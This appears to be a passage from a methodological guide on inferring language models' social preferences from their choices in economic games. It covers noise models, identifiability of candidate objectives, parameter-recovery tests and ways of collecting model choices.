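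In groups of four where each other member received 2 cents per token, cutting the net cost of contributing a token from 3 cents to 1 raised the average contribution from 4.9 tokens to 10.7. Both noise and altruism predict this increase. But in groups of two, where contributing a token cost 1 cent, raising the other person's return from 2 cents to 12 raised the average from 6.7 tokens to 14.5. A selfish player's mistakes should not depend on the other person's return. They also can't produce an average above 12.5 tokens, because a selfish logit player is always more likely to choose a smaller contribution than a larger one. Explaining these contributions therefore requires altruism as well as noise. *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments* (Palfrey and Prisbrey, 1996) similarly attributes excess contributions to random variation plus a few altruistic players.

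### Constant error and lapses

In a constant-error model, the player lapses with probability ε and picks one of the *K* options at random, but otherwise picks the best one. Each wrong option has probability ε/*K*, however bad it is. An investigator can also combine lapses with the logit rule. The table gives the probability of a mistake when there are two options.

| Utility lost by the mistake | Logit, λ = 1 | Constant error, ε = 0.1 | Logit with lapses, λ = 1, ε = 0.1 |
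|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.050 | 0.292 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.050 | 0.157 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The investigator can check which pattern the data follow by grouping scenarios by the size of the utility gap and plotting the mistake rate in each group. As the gap grows, the rate falls towards zero under the logit rule, stays flat under constant error, and levels off above zero when both are present. Each candidate objective needs its own plot, because the objective determines which choices are mistakes and how much utility each mistake loses.

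Including lapses in the model keeps a few strange answers from dominating the fit. With λ = 1, choosing an option worth 10 units of utility less than the best one lowers the log-likelihood by 10 under the logit rule, but by only 3 with a lapse rate of 10%. Without lapses, a few such mistakes lower the estimate of λ, which moves the candidate's predictions closer to chance in every other scenario.

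Adding random choice to a model can also make the estimated preferences worse. Chui and colleagues had people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, play 24 games with three options each. They rewrote the payoffs as units of a good plus an amount of money, then tried to recover the value of one unit from the choices. When the true value was 5, a logit model in which players responded to one another's actual play missed it by 14% on average. When they added to the model a share of players who chose uniformly at random, the average error rose to 827%. When the true value was 80, the error was 10% with or without the random players. Choices that ignore payoffs carry no information about what players value, so a fit that attributes many choices to such players has less information for estimating preferences.

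Replacing the random players with players who followed a mixture of simple rules reduced the error to 8% and 7%. The rules included picking the option with the highest possible payoff, the fairest possible outcome or the largest possible total. This worked for Chui and colleagues because they were estimating the value of a good. In a comparison of objectives, though, fairness and total payoff are among the candidates, and a noise model that included them would let a selfish objective fit fair choices.

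### Preferences that vary between choices

Goeree and colleagues note that noisy contributions could be either mistakes or rational responses to shifting preferences. In a random-preference model, the player draws new parameters for each choice and then picks the best option without error. Suppose a second mover draws the altruism weight *a* uniformly between 0 and 1. In the 4/3/1/0 game, this player cooperates whenever *a* exceeds 1/3, which happens two-thirds of the time.

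Doubling every payoff in the game distinguishes this model from the logit rule. The threshold stays at 1/3, so the player with varying preferences still cooperates two-thirds of the time. A logit player with *a* fixed at 0.5 and λ = 1 cooperates 62% of the time in the original game and 73% in the doubled one, because the utility gap has doubled.

A random-preference player who always puts a positive weight on both payoffs never picks an option that is worse for both people, but a logit player occasionally does. If the language model makes even one such choice, the random-preference candidate's likelihood is zero unless the investigator allows for lapses.

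Varying preferences can also link choices. If a player draws *a* once and then answers for both possible opening moves, the two answers in the 4/3/1/0 game will always match, since both thresholds are 1/3. Independent logit mistakes would sometimes make the answers differ. An investigator who asks only one question per conversation can't see this link.

### When players expect mistakes from each other

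In a quantal response equilibrium, every player makes noisy choices and correctly allows for everyone else's noise. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995. All the players' choice probabilities must satisfy the noisy choice rule at the same time (*From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, 2021). As λ grows without limit, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

For example, suppose both players in the sequential 4/3/1/0 game care about their own payoff and incur a penalty of 2 for defecting on a cooperator, with λ = 1. After cooperation, the second mover compares 3 with 4 − 2 = 2 and cooperates with probability 0.73. After defection, the second mover compares 0 with 1 and cooperates with probability 0.27. A first mover who allows for these probabilities expects 3 × 0.73, or about 2.19, from cooperating, and 4 × 0.27 + 1 × 0.73, or about 1.81, from defecting. The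 first mover therefore cooperates with probability 0.60. A first mover who expected perfect play would compare 3 with 1 and cooperate with probability 0.88.

An investigator can look for this in data by changing only the second mover's payoffs. Suppose the second mover's reward for mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 6. A second mover who makes no mistakes behaves as before, so a first mover who expects perfect play still cooperates 88% of the time. In quantal response equilibrium, the second mover makes fewer mistakes after cooperation, and the first mover's cooperation rises from 60% to 76%.

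In a sequential game, the investigator can calculate the equilibrium by working backwards from the last move. When players move at the same time, each player's probabilities depend on the other's, so the investigator has to solve for both together. *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* warns that guessing the probabilities and repeatedly updating them will not, in general, find the solution. A common shortcut treats the observed frequencies of play as each player's beliefs and fits an ordinary logit model. Bland and Turocy found that this gives systematically different results from the full calculation. In games whose equilibria involve randomising, the difference can be large enough to mislead investigators about how well the equilibrium model fits.

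Equilibrium also requires everyone's beliefs to be correct, which is a strong assumption. Among the students studied by Miettinen and colleagues, 47% of second movers cooperated after the first mover cooperated. Students who cooperated only in response to cooperation had predicted a rate of 67%, on average, and those who always defected had predicted 35%. An investigator can avoid this assumption by using a scripted partner and stating its rule in the prompt, or by asking the language model for its beliefs and using those.

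### A choice rule for repeated games

Abels and colleagues had language models play one to five rounds with scripted partners that followed stated rules. In each round, the model chose a whole number of tokens from 0 to 10. The researchers' choice rule combines the logit rule, lapses, short-sightedness and habit.

It is easier to follow with two options. Take two rounds of the 4/3/1/0 game in which both players move at once and the partner cooperates first, then copies the player's last move. A selfish player's first choice goes through these steps:

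1. *Discounting.* The player multiplies each later round's value by a further discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1. Cooperating now is worth 3 + 4*d*, because the partner will cooperate next round and the player can then defect. Defecting now is worth 4 + *d*. With *d* = 0.9, the values are 6.6 and 4.9.
2. *One-step planning.* Sometimes the player ignores the future completely and compares 3 with 4.
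3. *Precision and repetition.* The logit rule turns each pair of values into probabilities, after adding a repetition bias *b* to λ × value for whatever action the player took in the previous round. There is no previous round yet. With λ = 1, the player cooperates with probability 0.85 when planning ahead and 0.27 when not.
4. *Mixing.* If the player ignores the future 20% of the time, the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.27, or 0.73.
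5. *Lapses.* With a lapse rate of 5%, the final probability is 0.95 × 0.73 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.72.

No rounds follow the last one, so both kinds of planning compare 3 with 4. Allowing for lapses, a player who cooperated in the first round and has no repetition bias cooperates again with probability 0.28. With a repetition bias of *b* = 0.5, the probability is 0.38.

These mechanisms affect different rounds. Discounting and one-step planning can affect every round except the last, repetition bias affects every round except the first, and lapses can occur in any round. But the same choice can have several explanations. Abels and colleagues give the example of a low contribution, which could come from little concern for others, a short planning horizon or heavy discounting. They therefore estimated preferences and behavioural parameters together.

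The full model was tested on scenarios left out of the fitting. The choices came from three open-weight language models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, which were given written instructions about what to value. Simpler versions of the full model fixed preferences at the instructed values, removed some of the noise and planning errors, or did both.

| Simpler version | Preferences | Noise and planning | Result against the full model |
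|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect follower of instructions | Fixed at instructed values | Full planning, λ = 10,000 | Generally worse |
| Instructed preferences, all behavioural parameters | Fixed at instructed values | All fitted | Worse in every game, by a smaller margin |
| Instructed preferences, precision only | Fixed at instructed values | Full planning, λ fitted | Worse in every game |
| Almost no noise | Fitted | Full planning, λ = 10,000 | Worse |

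The comparisons covered log-likelihood, the share of choices predicted correctly, the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, and how closely predicted outcomes matched actual ones. The two versions marked "worse in every game" did significantly worse on every measure. Abels and colleagues report in their results that the version with almost no noise did worse on all measures, but in their conclusion they write that it did worse on "most metrics".

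The log-likelihoods for the two versions with λ = 10,000 are not very informative. Abels and colleagues measure utility in units of ten tokens, so for a purely selfish player, a choice that earns one token less than the best choice has 0.1 less utility. At λ = 10,000, the logit rule makes that choice e¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than the best one, so each such choice lowers the log-likelihood by 1,000. Almost any model with a realistic amount of noise would do better. Abels and colleagues' measure of correctly predicted choices is a fairer test because it depends only on which action has the highest probability under the model.

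The second row of the table is better evidence about preferences, since both models in that comparison can adjust for noise. It suggests that the language models did not act exactly on the priorities in their instructions. For instance, when they were told to care only about the environment, their estimated environmental weight averaged 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss, but only 0.42 in a game about using a shared resource. None of the four comparisons removes lapses, repetition bias or short-sightedness on its own, so they don't show which of these mechanisms matters.

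### Noise peculiar to language models

A language model may favour an option because of its label or its position in the list. Breitmoser (2017), in *Discrete Choice with Presentation Effects*, adapted the logit rule to account for similar effects in people, such as their tendency to prefer round numbers. The probability of an option is proportional to exp(λ × utility + pull), where the pull depends only on how the experimenter presents the option. Across several dictator-game experiments, Breitmoser's model explained about 85% of the variance in the choices it was fitted to and 80% in new ones, compared with about 60% and 40% for standard models such as ordinary logit.

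Ignoring such a pull can make one objective look like another. Suppose a selfish second mover with λ = 1 has a pull of 2 towards the label "A". If cooperation is always option A in the 4/3/1/0 game, the player cooperates with a cooperator 73% of the time, the same rate as an altruist with *a* = 2/3 and no pull. If cooperation is always option B, the rate is 5%. If each order is used half the time, the average is 39%, still above the 27% expected with no pull. Balancing the order helps, but the investigator should also include the pull in the model. To estimate it separately from utility, the investigator has to vary labels and payoffs independently.

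Arithmetic slips are another source of error. A model whose objective is total payoff can choose the wrong option because it added two payoffs incorrectly, which has little to do with the size of the utility gap. It may make the same slip whenever it is given the same numbers, so repeating the scenario won't average the mistake away. The logit rule treats these repeated mistakes as independent. An investigator can look for slips by checking whether mistakes cluster in scenarios with harder sums, or avoid them by putting the totals in the prompt. Chui and colleagues avoided the problem with human players by showing them payoffs that needed no further calculation.

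Sampling temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each token, the small unit of text it generates. The model gives every possible token a score, divides the scores by the temperature and applies the logit formula. If the scores for "A" and "B" differ by 1.2, the model picks the higher-scoring one 77% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.6. As the temperature approaches zero, this rate approaches 100%.

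Sampling a token at a given temperature looks like the logit choice rule, but the temperature acts on token scores, while λ acts on the utilities in the investigator's candidate objective. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows that when the answer is a single token and each option's score is its utility times a scale factor, plus a constant shared by all the options, λ is that scale factor divided by the temperature. If the model reasons in writing first, the temperature affects every token of the reasoning and there is no such simple formula.

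A sampling temperature of zero does not make λ infinite. A model may answer each scenario the same way every time, yet contradict a candidate's predictions in many scenarios. That candidate will have a low λ, while another fitted to the same answers may have a high one. Abels and colleagues used a sampling temperature of 0.6 throughout their study but still had to estimate λ separately for each combination of model, instructions and game.

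### How the noise model can change the winner

Suppose a language model plays two dictator scenarios 100 times each. In the first, it can give up 1 point so that the other player gains 3. In the second, it can give up 50 points so that the other player gains 48. The model gives 60 times in the first scenario and never in the second.

A selfish player should never give, so 60 of the 200 choices are mistakes under the selfish candidate. A player who cares about total payoff should give in the cheap scenario, where giving raises the total by 2, but not in the expensive one, where it lowers the total by 2. Under the total-payoff candidate, 40 choices are therefore mistakes. The table shows the log-likelihoods after fitting either the constant error rate or λ, with the better score in bold.

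| Candidate | Constant error | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −122.2 | **−70.9** |
| Total payoff | **−100.1** | −100.1 |

With a constant error rate, total payoff fits better than selfishness because fewer of the model's choices are mistakes under it. With the logit rule, selfishness fits better because every mistake under it loses the model only 1 point. At the best-fitting λ of about 0.12, a selfish player gives 47% of the time when giving loses it 1 point, and almost never in the scenario where giving loses it much more. Under total payoff, a mistake loses 2 points in either scenario, so the logit rule predicts the same mistake rate in both and the score is the same as with constant error.

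The model gave more than half the time in the cheap scenario, which a selfish logit player would not do on average, so the selfish candidate's win under the logit rule doesn't mean that the model is selfish. Altruism with *a* = 0.4 and λ = 2 matches both giving rates almost exactly and scores −67.3, although *a* is an extra free parameter.

An investigator can fit every candidate with the logit rule, with constant error and with both combined, and report whether the ranking changes. The choice of noise model sometimes makes little difference. In the eight comparisons that Miettinen and colleagues ran, social welfare and reciprocity were among the best performers, although *homo moralis* or inequity aversion beat them in some.

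## Choosing games that can tell the candidates apart

Two candidates can describe quite different objectives and still assign the same probability to every choice in an experiment. Repeating the experiment doesn't help, because more answers only make the estimates of the same choice rates more precise. Candidates, or values of a parameter, are *identifiable* if the available choices could in principle distinguish them. This depends on the games, so an investigator can check it before collecting any data.

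### Different objectives that fit the same choices

Suppose a language model is the second mover in the sequential prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. It cooperates 90% of the time after the first mover cooperates, and defects 80% of the time after the first mover defects. Under the logit rule, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over the other equals λ times the utility gap. Odds of 9 to 1 and 4 to 1 therefore give two equations:

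- After cooperation, λ × (utility of cooperating − utility of defecting) = ln 9, or 2.20.
- After defection, λ × (utility of defecting − utility of cooperating) = ln 4, or 1.39.

For a player who cares about its own payoff and a norm penalty ξ, the two utility gaps are ξ − 1 and 1. The second equation gives λ = 1.39, and the first then gives ξ = 2.58. For an inequity-averse player, the gaps are 4β − 1 and 1 + 4α. If α is 0, the equations give λ = 1.39 and β = 0.65. Both candidates fit the two rates exactly. They agree because a player can break the rule or get ahead only by defecting on a cooperator. Guilt over the resulting 4-point lead lowers utility by 4β, which equals the norm penalty of 2.58.

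If α is free as well, inequity aversion has three parameters to fit two rates. The combination α = 0.2, β = 0.96 and λ = 0.77 also fits exactly, as does any other with β = 0.65 + 1.58α and λ = 1.39/(1 + 4α). Even an investigator who knew the player was inequity-averse couldn't tell from these choices how envious it was.

All of these fits drop Fehr and Schmidt's original restriction that β is no greater than α. Under that restriction, 4β − 1 is always smaller than 1 + 4α, so the player would cooperate with cooperators less reliably than it defects on defectors, which contradicts the rates of 90% and 80% respectively. *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) provides good evidence for dropping the restriction. It estimated both parameters for 61 people and found that 23 had a β above their α, and that the two parameters were practically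 uncorrelated.

*Homo moralis* can also fit these two rates, with κ = 0.56 and λ = 3.18, provided the player cooperates as first mover.

### Payoffs that separate them

Defecting on a cooperator gains T − R points under either of the first two candidates. The norm penalty subtracts a fixed amount, ξ, while guilt subtracts β × (T − S), which depends on how unequal the payoffs become. The investigator can separate the candidates by keeping T − R the same and making T − S smaller. With payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 2.8 and S = 2.5, defecting on a cooperator still gains 1 point, but the defector's lead falls from 4 points to 1.5.

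The penalty candidate's utility gap after cooperation is still ξ − 1, so it still predicts 90% cooperation. The inequity-aversion candidate's gap is now 1.5β − 1, or −0.03 when β is 0.65, so it predicts 49% cooperation.

Letting α vary doesn't rescue inequity aversion. The first game requires λ(4β − 1) = ln 9, so 4λβ = ln 9 + λ. In the second game, the log odds of cooperating are

λ(1.5β − 1) = 0.375 × (ln 9 + λ) − λ = 0.82 − 0.625λ

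The predicted cooperation rate rises as λ falls. As λ approaches 0, α and β must grow without limit to keep the fit to the first game, the log odds approach 0.82, and the rate approaches 70%. Requiring β to be below 1, as Fehr and Schmidt do, lowers the maximum to 59%. A negative α, which means caring about someone who is ahead, requires a larger λ and lowers the prediction to below 49%, so the social-welfare candidate can't reach 90% either.

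| Candidate, fitted to the first game | λ | Second game: cooperates after cooperation | Second game: defects after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff with penalty, ξ = 2.58 | 1.39 | 90% | 60% |
| Inequity aversion, α = 0, β = 0.65 | 1.39 | 49% | 60% |
| Inequity aversion, α = 0.2, β = 0.96 | 0.77 | 58% | 61% |
| Inequity aversion, α and β without limit | near 0 | 70% | 63% |
| *Homo moralis*, κ = 0.56, cooperates first | 3.18 | 9% | 60% |

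The comparison depends on using the same λ in both games. If λ can differ between them, inequity aversion with α = 0.16 and β = 0.90 reaches 90% in the second game when λ is raised to 6.3. It then predicts 97% defection after defection, instead of about 60%. So the responses to defection are worth collecting even though they barely distinguish the candidates when λ is fixed.

The six prisoner's dilemmas that Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o do not separate guilt from a fixed penalty. T − S was 80 points in four of the games and 60 in the other two. With the fitted β of 0.61, guilt lowers the value of defecting on a cooperator by 49 or 37 points, more than the gain from defecting in each game. A fixed penalty of 49 points also predicts cooperation in all six games, and in four of them it gives nearly the same utility gap. Lu and colleagues say they are not trying to establish identification,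 and they mention the limited strategic variation and the uniformity of GPT-4o's answers.

Looking for the point at which a player should switch from one option to the other helps find payoffs that separate the candidates. When a player chooses each option half the time, the logit rule implies that the two options have equal utility, whatever λ is. The switching point therefore measures the preference, and how abruptly the choices change around it measures λ. If T − R stays at 1, the inequity-averse player with α = 0 switches when T − S falls to about 1.55. The penalty player doesn't respond to T − S, but switches when T − R rises to 2.58.

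Blanco and colleagues used switching points to measure envy and guilt in separate games. To measure envy, they asked each person which offers they would accept in an ultimatum game over £20. Someone who rejects £6 and accepts £7 is roughly indifferent at £6.50, where the proposer would keep £13.50. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so 6.5 − 7α = 0 and the envy parameter α is 0.93. To measure guilt, they gave each person 21 choices between two options. One option was always to keep £20 and leave the other person nothing, and the other paid both people the same amount, which ranged from £0 to £20 each. Someone who switches to equal payments at £10 each is roughly indifferent at £9.50, so 20 − 20β = 9.5 and the guilt parameter β is 0.525. An ordinary dictator game would show only whether β was above or below 1/2. The analysis left out 11 of the original 72 people because they had no single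 switching point in one of the games.

Abels and colleagues varied several features of their games for the same purpose. Contributions helped the environment in some public goods scenarios and harmed it in others, so concern for the partner and concern for the environment sometimes favoured opposite choices. In some scenarios they also gave one player a head start of 10 or 30 tokens, which matters to a player who dislikes inequality but not to one who cares only about the total payoff.

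Without such variation, a selfish player can look considerate. When Abels and colleagues gave language models no instructions about what to value, the models' partners still earned a substantial amount in two of the three games, although the models' estimated concern for the partner's payoff was close to zero. In the shared-resource game, for example, taking too much lowers both players' returns, so even a selfish player can benefit from restraint.

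### Parameters that no payoffs can separate

Some ambiguities remain whatever payoffs the investigator chooses. One is the trade-off, already described, between the scale of utility and the precision λ. If a player cares only about the norm penalty and cooperates with cooperators 90% of the time, then λξ = 2.20, so ξ = 1 with λ = 2.20 and ξ = 3 with λ = 0.73 are the same candidate.

The usual solution is to fix the scale by convention. The worked example did this by giving the player's own payoff a weight of 1. Abels and colleagues instead require the weights on material payoffs, inequality and the environment to add up to 1, using the absolute value of the inequality weight. The two conventions give the same choice probabilities, but the second also covers a model that puts no weight on material payoffs.

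Either way, only the ratios between weights are meaningful. An environmental weight of 0.6 and a material weight of 0.3 mean that the player would give up two tokens for one environmental unit. Abels and colleagues point out that, under their convention, a higher environmental weight leaves less for the others, so estimates of different weights can be negatively correlated for purely arithmetical reasons.

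Miettinen and colleagues found that inequity aversion and social welfare have the same formula, so no game can separate them without the limits each places on its parameters. The investigator can fit that formula once and report where the estimates fall. A negative weight on the payoff of someone who is ahead indicates envy, and a positive weight indicates concern for total welfare.

Other parameters can't be estimated separately in one particular game but can be in others. In Charness and Rabin's reciprocity formula, σ is the weight on the payoff of someone who is ahead, and θ is subtracted from it if that person has misbehaved. A second mover in a prisoner's dilemma can fall behind only by cooperating with a defector. If defection counts as misbehaviour, the second mover's choices depend on σ and θ only through σ − θ, so neither can be estimated separately from that game.

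Estimates of such parameters can be strange. When Miettinen and colleagues fitted one reciprocity model to all their students, the estimated weight on the payoff of a first mover who had defected was −1.91. About 85% of the students had defected in response to defection, and a more negative weight makes that response more probable under the model. They conclude that they would need richer interactions to tell their models apart. Adding a dictator game in which the player is behind but nobody has misbehaved would help. Choices in that game depend only on σ, so they can be used to estimate it, and the responses to defection can then be used to estimate θ.

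### What the player expects the other player to do

A first mover's choice depends on the reply it expects, so different combinations of preferences and beliefs can produce the same behaviour. In the 4/3/1/0 game calculated earlier, a first mover that cooperates half the time could be selfish and expect a one-third chance that the second mover will cooperate in return, or it could be inequity-averse with α = 0.5 and expect a 60% chance.

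Ultimatum offers have the same problem. A selfish proposer who fears rejection may offer half, just as a fair-minded one would. Fehr and Schmidt had used proposers' offers to estimate guilt, but Blanco and colleagues chose not to. Their responders rejected low offers so often that, under the inequity-aversion model, any proposer who knew the true rejection rates should have offered half, however little guilt they felt. Of the 33 people with a guilt parameter β above 0.5, 18 offered half, as did 11 of the 26 with β below 0.5. The model predicts that people with β above 0.5 will offer half whatever they believe about rejection rates, so wrong beliefs can't explain why 15 of them didn't. For people with β below 0.5, the model allows offers of half or less, depending on those beliefs.

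The simplest remedy is to rely on second-mover choices. If a candidate is based only on payoffs or on a stated rule, its predictions for these choices don't depend on beliefs. Beliefs can still matter for *homo moralis* and for reciprocity based on the other player's intentions.

Another remedy is to tell the model how its partner will behave, which removes uncertainty about the partner as long as the model understands and believes the description. Abels and colleagues stated the partner's rule in the prompt, such as contributing the same amount every round, and used it to calculate the value of each action. They note that they haven't tested whether their results hold for partners whose behaviour is unknown or changes.

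If the partner's behaviour must remain uncertain, the investigator can ask the model for its beliefs and use the answers in the fit. Assuming the same belief for everyone could make a difference in beliefs look like a difference in preferences. Miettinen and colleagues modelled their students' beliefs about second movers as a weighted combination of the true cooperation rate (estimated weight 0.53), the student's own behaviour (0.27) and a term for optimism (0.19).

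It is less clear whether a language model acts on the beliefs it reports. As second mover in Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-4o almost always copied the first mover, but on average it predicted that the other player would cooperate 67% of the time after cooperation and 33% after defection. Human subjects' predictions were much closer to their own behaviour. GPT-4o may have expected others to behave differently from itself, or it may have produced plausible numbers unconnected to its choices. An investigator can test this by stating in the prompt how likely the partner is to cooperate and varying that probability. If the model's first moves don't respond to the stated probability, there is little reason to think its reported beliefs explain them.

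### Repeated play

Repeated play can hide the difference between selfishness and reciprocity. Suppose a player plays five rounds of the 4/3/1/0 game, with simultaneous moves, against a partner who cooperates first and then copies the player's last move. A selfish player who plans ahead cooperates for four rounds and defects in the fifth, for a total of 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 16 points. A reciprocating player cooperates in all five. Only the last round distinguishes them, and averaging cooperation over the whole game shrinks the difference to 80% versus 100%.

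The last round is the informative one if the player knows it is the last, because there is no future to plan for. Abels and colleagues estimated language models' preferences from one-shot choice tasks and used those preferences to predict the models' choices in the games. The models earned more for themselves than predicted, including in the last round, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation.

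Changing the partner can make every round informative. If the partner always cooperates, the selfish player defects from the start because cooperating would gain it nothing in later rounds, while the player who returns good for good keeps cooperating. A partner who always defects is much less useful, since both players soon defect every time.

### Preferences or bad planning

Choices also depend on how well the player works out what to do. Take a two-round version of the last game with the same copying partner, and suppose that a player with λ = 1 cooperates half the time in the first round. At least three descriptions fit:

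- A selfish player discounts the second round to a third of its value, which makes cooperating and defecting equally attractive.
- A selfish player gives both rounds full weight but forgets about the second round 62% of the time.
- A player with an altruism weight of 1/3 never thinks about the second round.

In the second round, after mutual cooperation, the altruist still cooperates half the time, but the selfish players cooperate only 27% of the time. To separate the two selfish players, the investigator could double all the payoffs. The first would still cooperate in half of the opening rounds and the second in about 45%, a difference that would take many repetitions to detect. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and planning together doesn't guarantee a unique way to separate preferences from planning.

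A more basic limit is that knowing exactly what someone will do in every situation is not enough on its own to determine what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two. The same behaviour could come from a person who wants nothing and whose planner always produces it, from a perfect maximiser of some reward, or from a perfect minimiser of that reward's opposite.

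The last possibility has an exact counterpart in the logit rule, because exp(λ × utility) is unchanged when both λ and the utility switch sign. A player who likes total payoff and usually chooses what it likes has the same choice probabilities as one who hates total payoff and usually chooses what it hates. Investigators rule out the second description by assuming that λ is at least 0, and no number of games can test that assumption.

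Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program's length, and the extreme explanations are close to the shortest possible. They also conjecture that the explanation most people would find reasonable is considerably longer, because it has to specify many human biases. They support this with evidence that people disagree about which behaviour is rational.

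These results apply to an observer who assumes nothing about the planner. An investigator who fits a noise model makes substantial assumptions, and under them the data can favour one objective over another. The conclusion still depends on assumptions that the choices can't establish, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative. Some of these can be tested indirectly in a language model. For instance, putting the total payoffs in the prompt makes planning easier without changing the outcomes. If the model then chooses differently, there is reason to suspect that planning mistakes affected its original choices.

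Too much freedom in the noise model causes a similar problem. Suppose a second mover defects on cooperators 90% of the time in the 4/3/1/0 game, although cooperating would give a total payoff of 6 and defecting only 4. Its objective could still be total payoff if a random term adds 10 to the value of defecting nine times out of ten and subtracts 90 the rest of the time. The random term averages zero, and total payoff fits the choices perfectly. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok proved more generally in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium can match any pattern of choices in any one-shot game if the investigator can choose the distribution of the random terms freely enough.

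A good fit is therefore informative only if the noise model rules out some patterns of choices. With λ at or above 0, the logit rule predicts that the player will choose the better option at least as often as the worse one. Using one λ for several games is stricter, because the size of each utility gap then determines how often the player should make a mistake.

### Trying out the experiment on simulated players

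An investigator can find many of these problems in advance by running the planned experiment on simulated players. Wilson and Collins describe a recovery test for parameters:

1. Choose parameter values and simulate the choices of a player who has them, in the planned games and with the planned number of repetitions.
2. Fit the candidate to the simulated choices as if the true values were unknown.
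3. Repeat this for many sets of values, and plot the recovered values against the true ones.

A weak relationship means the code has a mistake or the experiment can't measure the parameter. Wilson and Collins also recommend checking whether the recovered parameters are correlated when the true ones were not. In the worked example with α free, the estimates of α and β would be spread along the line β = 0.65 + 1.58α, which would show that the first game can't separate them.

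The simulated values should cover the range the investigator expects to find. In Wilson and Collins's example, a simulated player learned over 1,000 trials which of two slot machines paid out more often, and the test recovered the player's precision best when that precision was between 1 and 10. Above that range, players with different precisions behave almost identically. This is a particular concern with language models that answer almost every scenario the same way. If such a model always picks the better option, the likelihood keeps rising as the precision λ grows, so there is no finite best estimate. Scenarios close to the expected switching point are more likely to produce a mixture of answers.

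A second kind of recovery test checks how often fitting picks out the candidate that generated the choices. The investigator simulates many sets of choices from each candidate, fits every candidate to every set and counts how often each one wins. The result is a *confusion matrix*, with a row for the candidate that generated the choices and a column for the candidate that won. In the table below, each simulated player makes 20 choices after a first mover has cooperated. Each cell gives two percentages of wins, the first with all 20 choices in the 4/3/1/0 game and the second with ten in that game and ten in the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2.8 and 2.5. To keep the calculation short, the parameters stay fixed at their values from the worked example, with λ = 1.39 for all three candidates, and ties are split evenly.

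| Candidate that generated the choices | Selfish wins | Inequity aversion wins (α = 0) | Penalty wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Inequity aversion (α = 0) | 0 / 0 | 50 / 95 | 50 / 5 |
| Own payoff with penalty | 0 / 0 | 50 / 7 | 50 / 93 |

Each row adds up to 100%, and a good experiment has high numbers on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The first game identifies selfish players but distinguishes between the other two candidates no better than chance. Moving half of the choices to the second game largely solves this problem without adding any choices.

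A row of the confusion matrix shows how often a candidate wins when it is true. After the real experiment, the investigator reads down a column instead, to learn how likely a candidate is to be true given that it has won. *Neurocomputational mechanisms of confidence in self and others* (2022), a study of how people judge confidence, simulated 200 datasets from each of three models, matching the real study's participants and trials. It reports both a confusion matrix and an *inversion matrix*, which gives the probability that each model generated the data when a particular model wins.

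The inversion matrix depends on how plausible the candidates were beforehand. If all three candidates in the table were equally plausible, a win for the penalty in the two-game experiment means it is about 95% likely to be true. If inequity aversion was nine times as plausible as the penalty, the probability is only about two-thirds.

*How the self-concept structures social role learning* (2025) reports a perfect confusion matrix, in which every model was identified as the best explanation of the data it had generated, again with 200 simulations. But all such tests assume that one of the candidates produced the choices. Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best-case scenario because the real process is probably more complicated than any of the models.

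A recovery test is more useful before data collection than after. *Transsaccadic working memory in healthy ageing and neurodegenerative disease* (2026) compares a test run beforehand to a power calculation, which tells researchers whether a planned study is large enough to detect an effect. Once the data exist, researchers can see directly whether they strongly favour one model. The same study points out that a failed recovery isn't always a fault in the analysis. If a complicated model and a simple one produce the same data, a good method will choose the simple one, even when the simulated choices came from the complicated one. In the 4/3/1/0 game, for instance, the norm penalty fits the choices of an inequity-averse player with α = 0.2 equally well with one parameter fewer, so a score that counts free parameters would attribute those choices to the norm penalty. Adding the second game would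 fix this, but changing the score wouldn't.

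## Collecting choices from a language model

The investigator presents the games to the language model and records its choices. An observation is a single choice plus everything that could have affected it: the exact prompt, the order and labels of the options, the model version, the settings, and any reasoning the model wrote first. A scenario is one game with one set of payoffs, one role and one wording. Asking the same question again produces another observation of the same scenario.

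### Sampled answers or token probabilities

One way to measure how often a model cooperates is to ask it many times and count the cooperative answers. If the true rate is 70%, a sample of 100 answers has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. When the answer is a single token, such as "A" or "B", a single query is enough, because the model's token scores give the exact probability of each answer.

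Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read these probabilities, but whether they are available for a proprietary model depends on the provider. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster read the probabilities directly from seven open-weight models. For some tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they used probabilities that Google reported. They sampled repeatedly from the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

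"A" may correspond to several tokens, for instance with and without a space in front, so the investigator has to add their probabilities together. Some probability also goes to tokens that aren't answers. Llama 3.1 70B put only 76% on A and B combined. If that were 50% on A and 26% on B, the investigator would record A's share as 50/76, or 66%, and should also report the 24% on other tokens.

This shortcut doesn't work when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the probability of the final token depends on that reasoning, which varies between runs. Suppose a model's reasoning favors A on 70% of runs and B on the rest, and the model then gives the favored answer with probability 99%. Overall, it chooses A about 70% of the time, but the probability of A at the final token is either 99% or 1%. To estimate the 70%, the investigator has to sample the reasoning many times,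 and reading the final token's probability on each run then adds almost no information beyond counting the answers.

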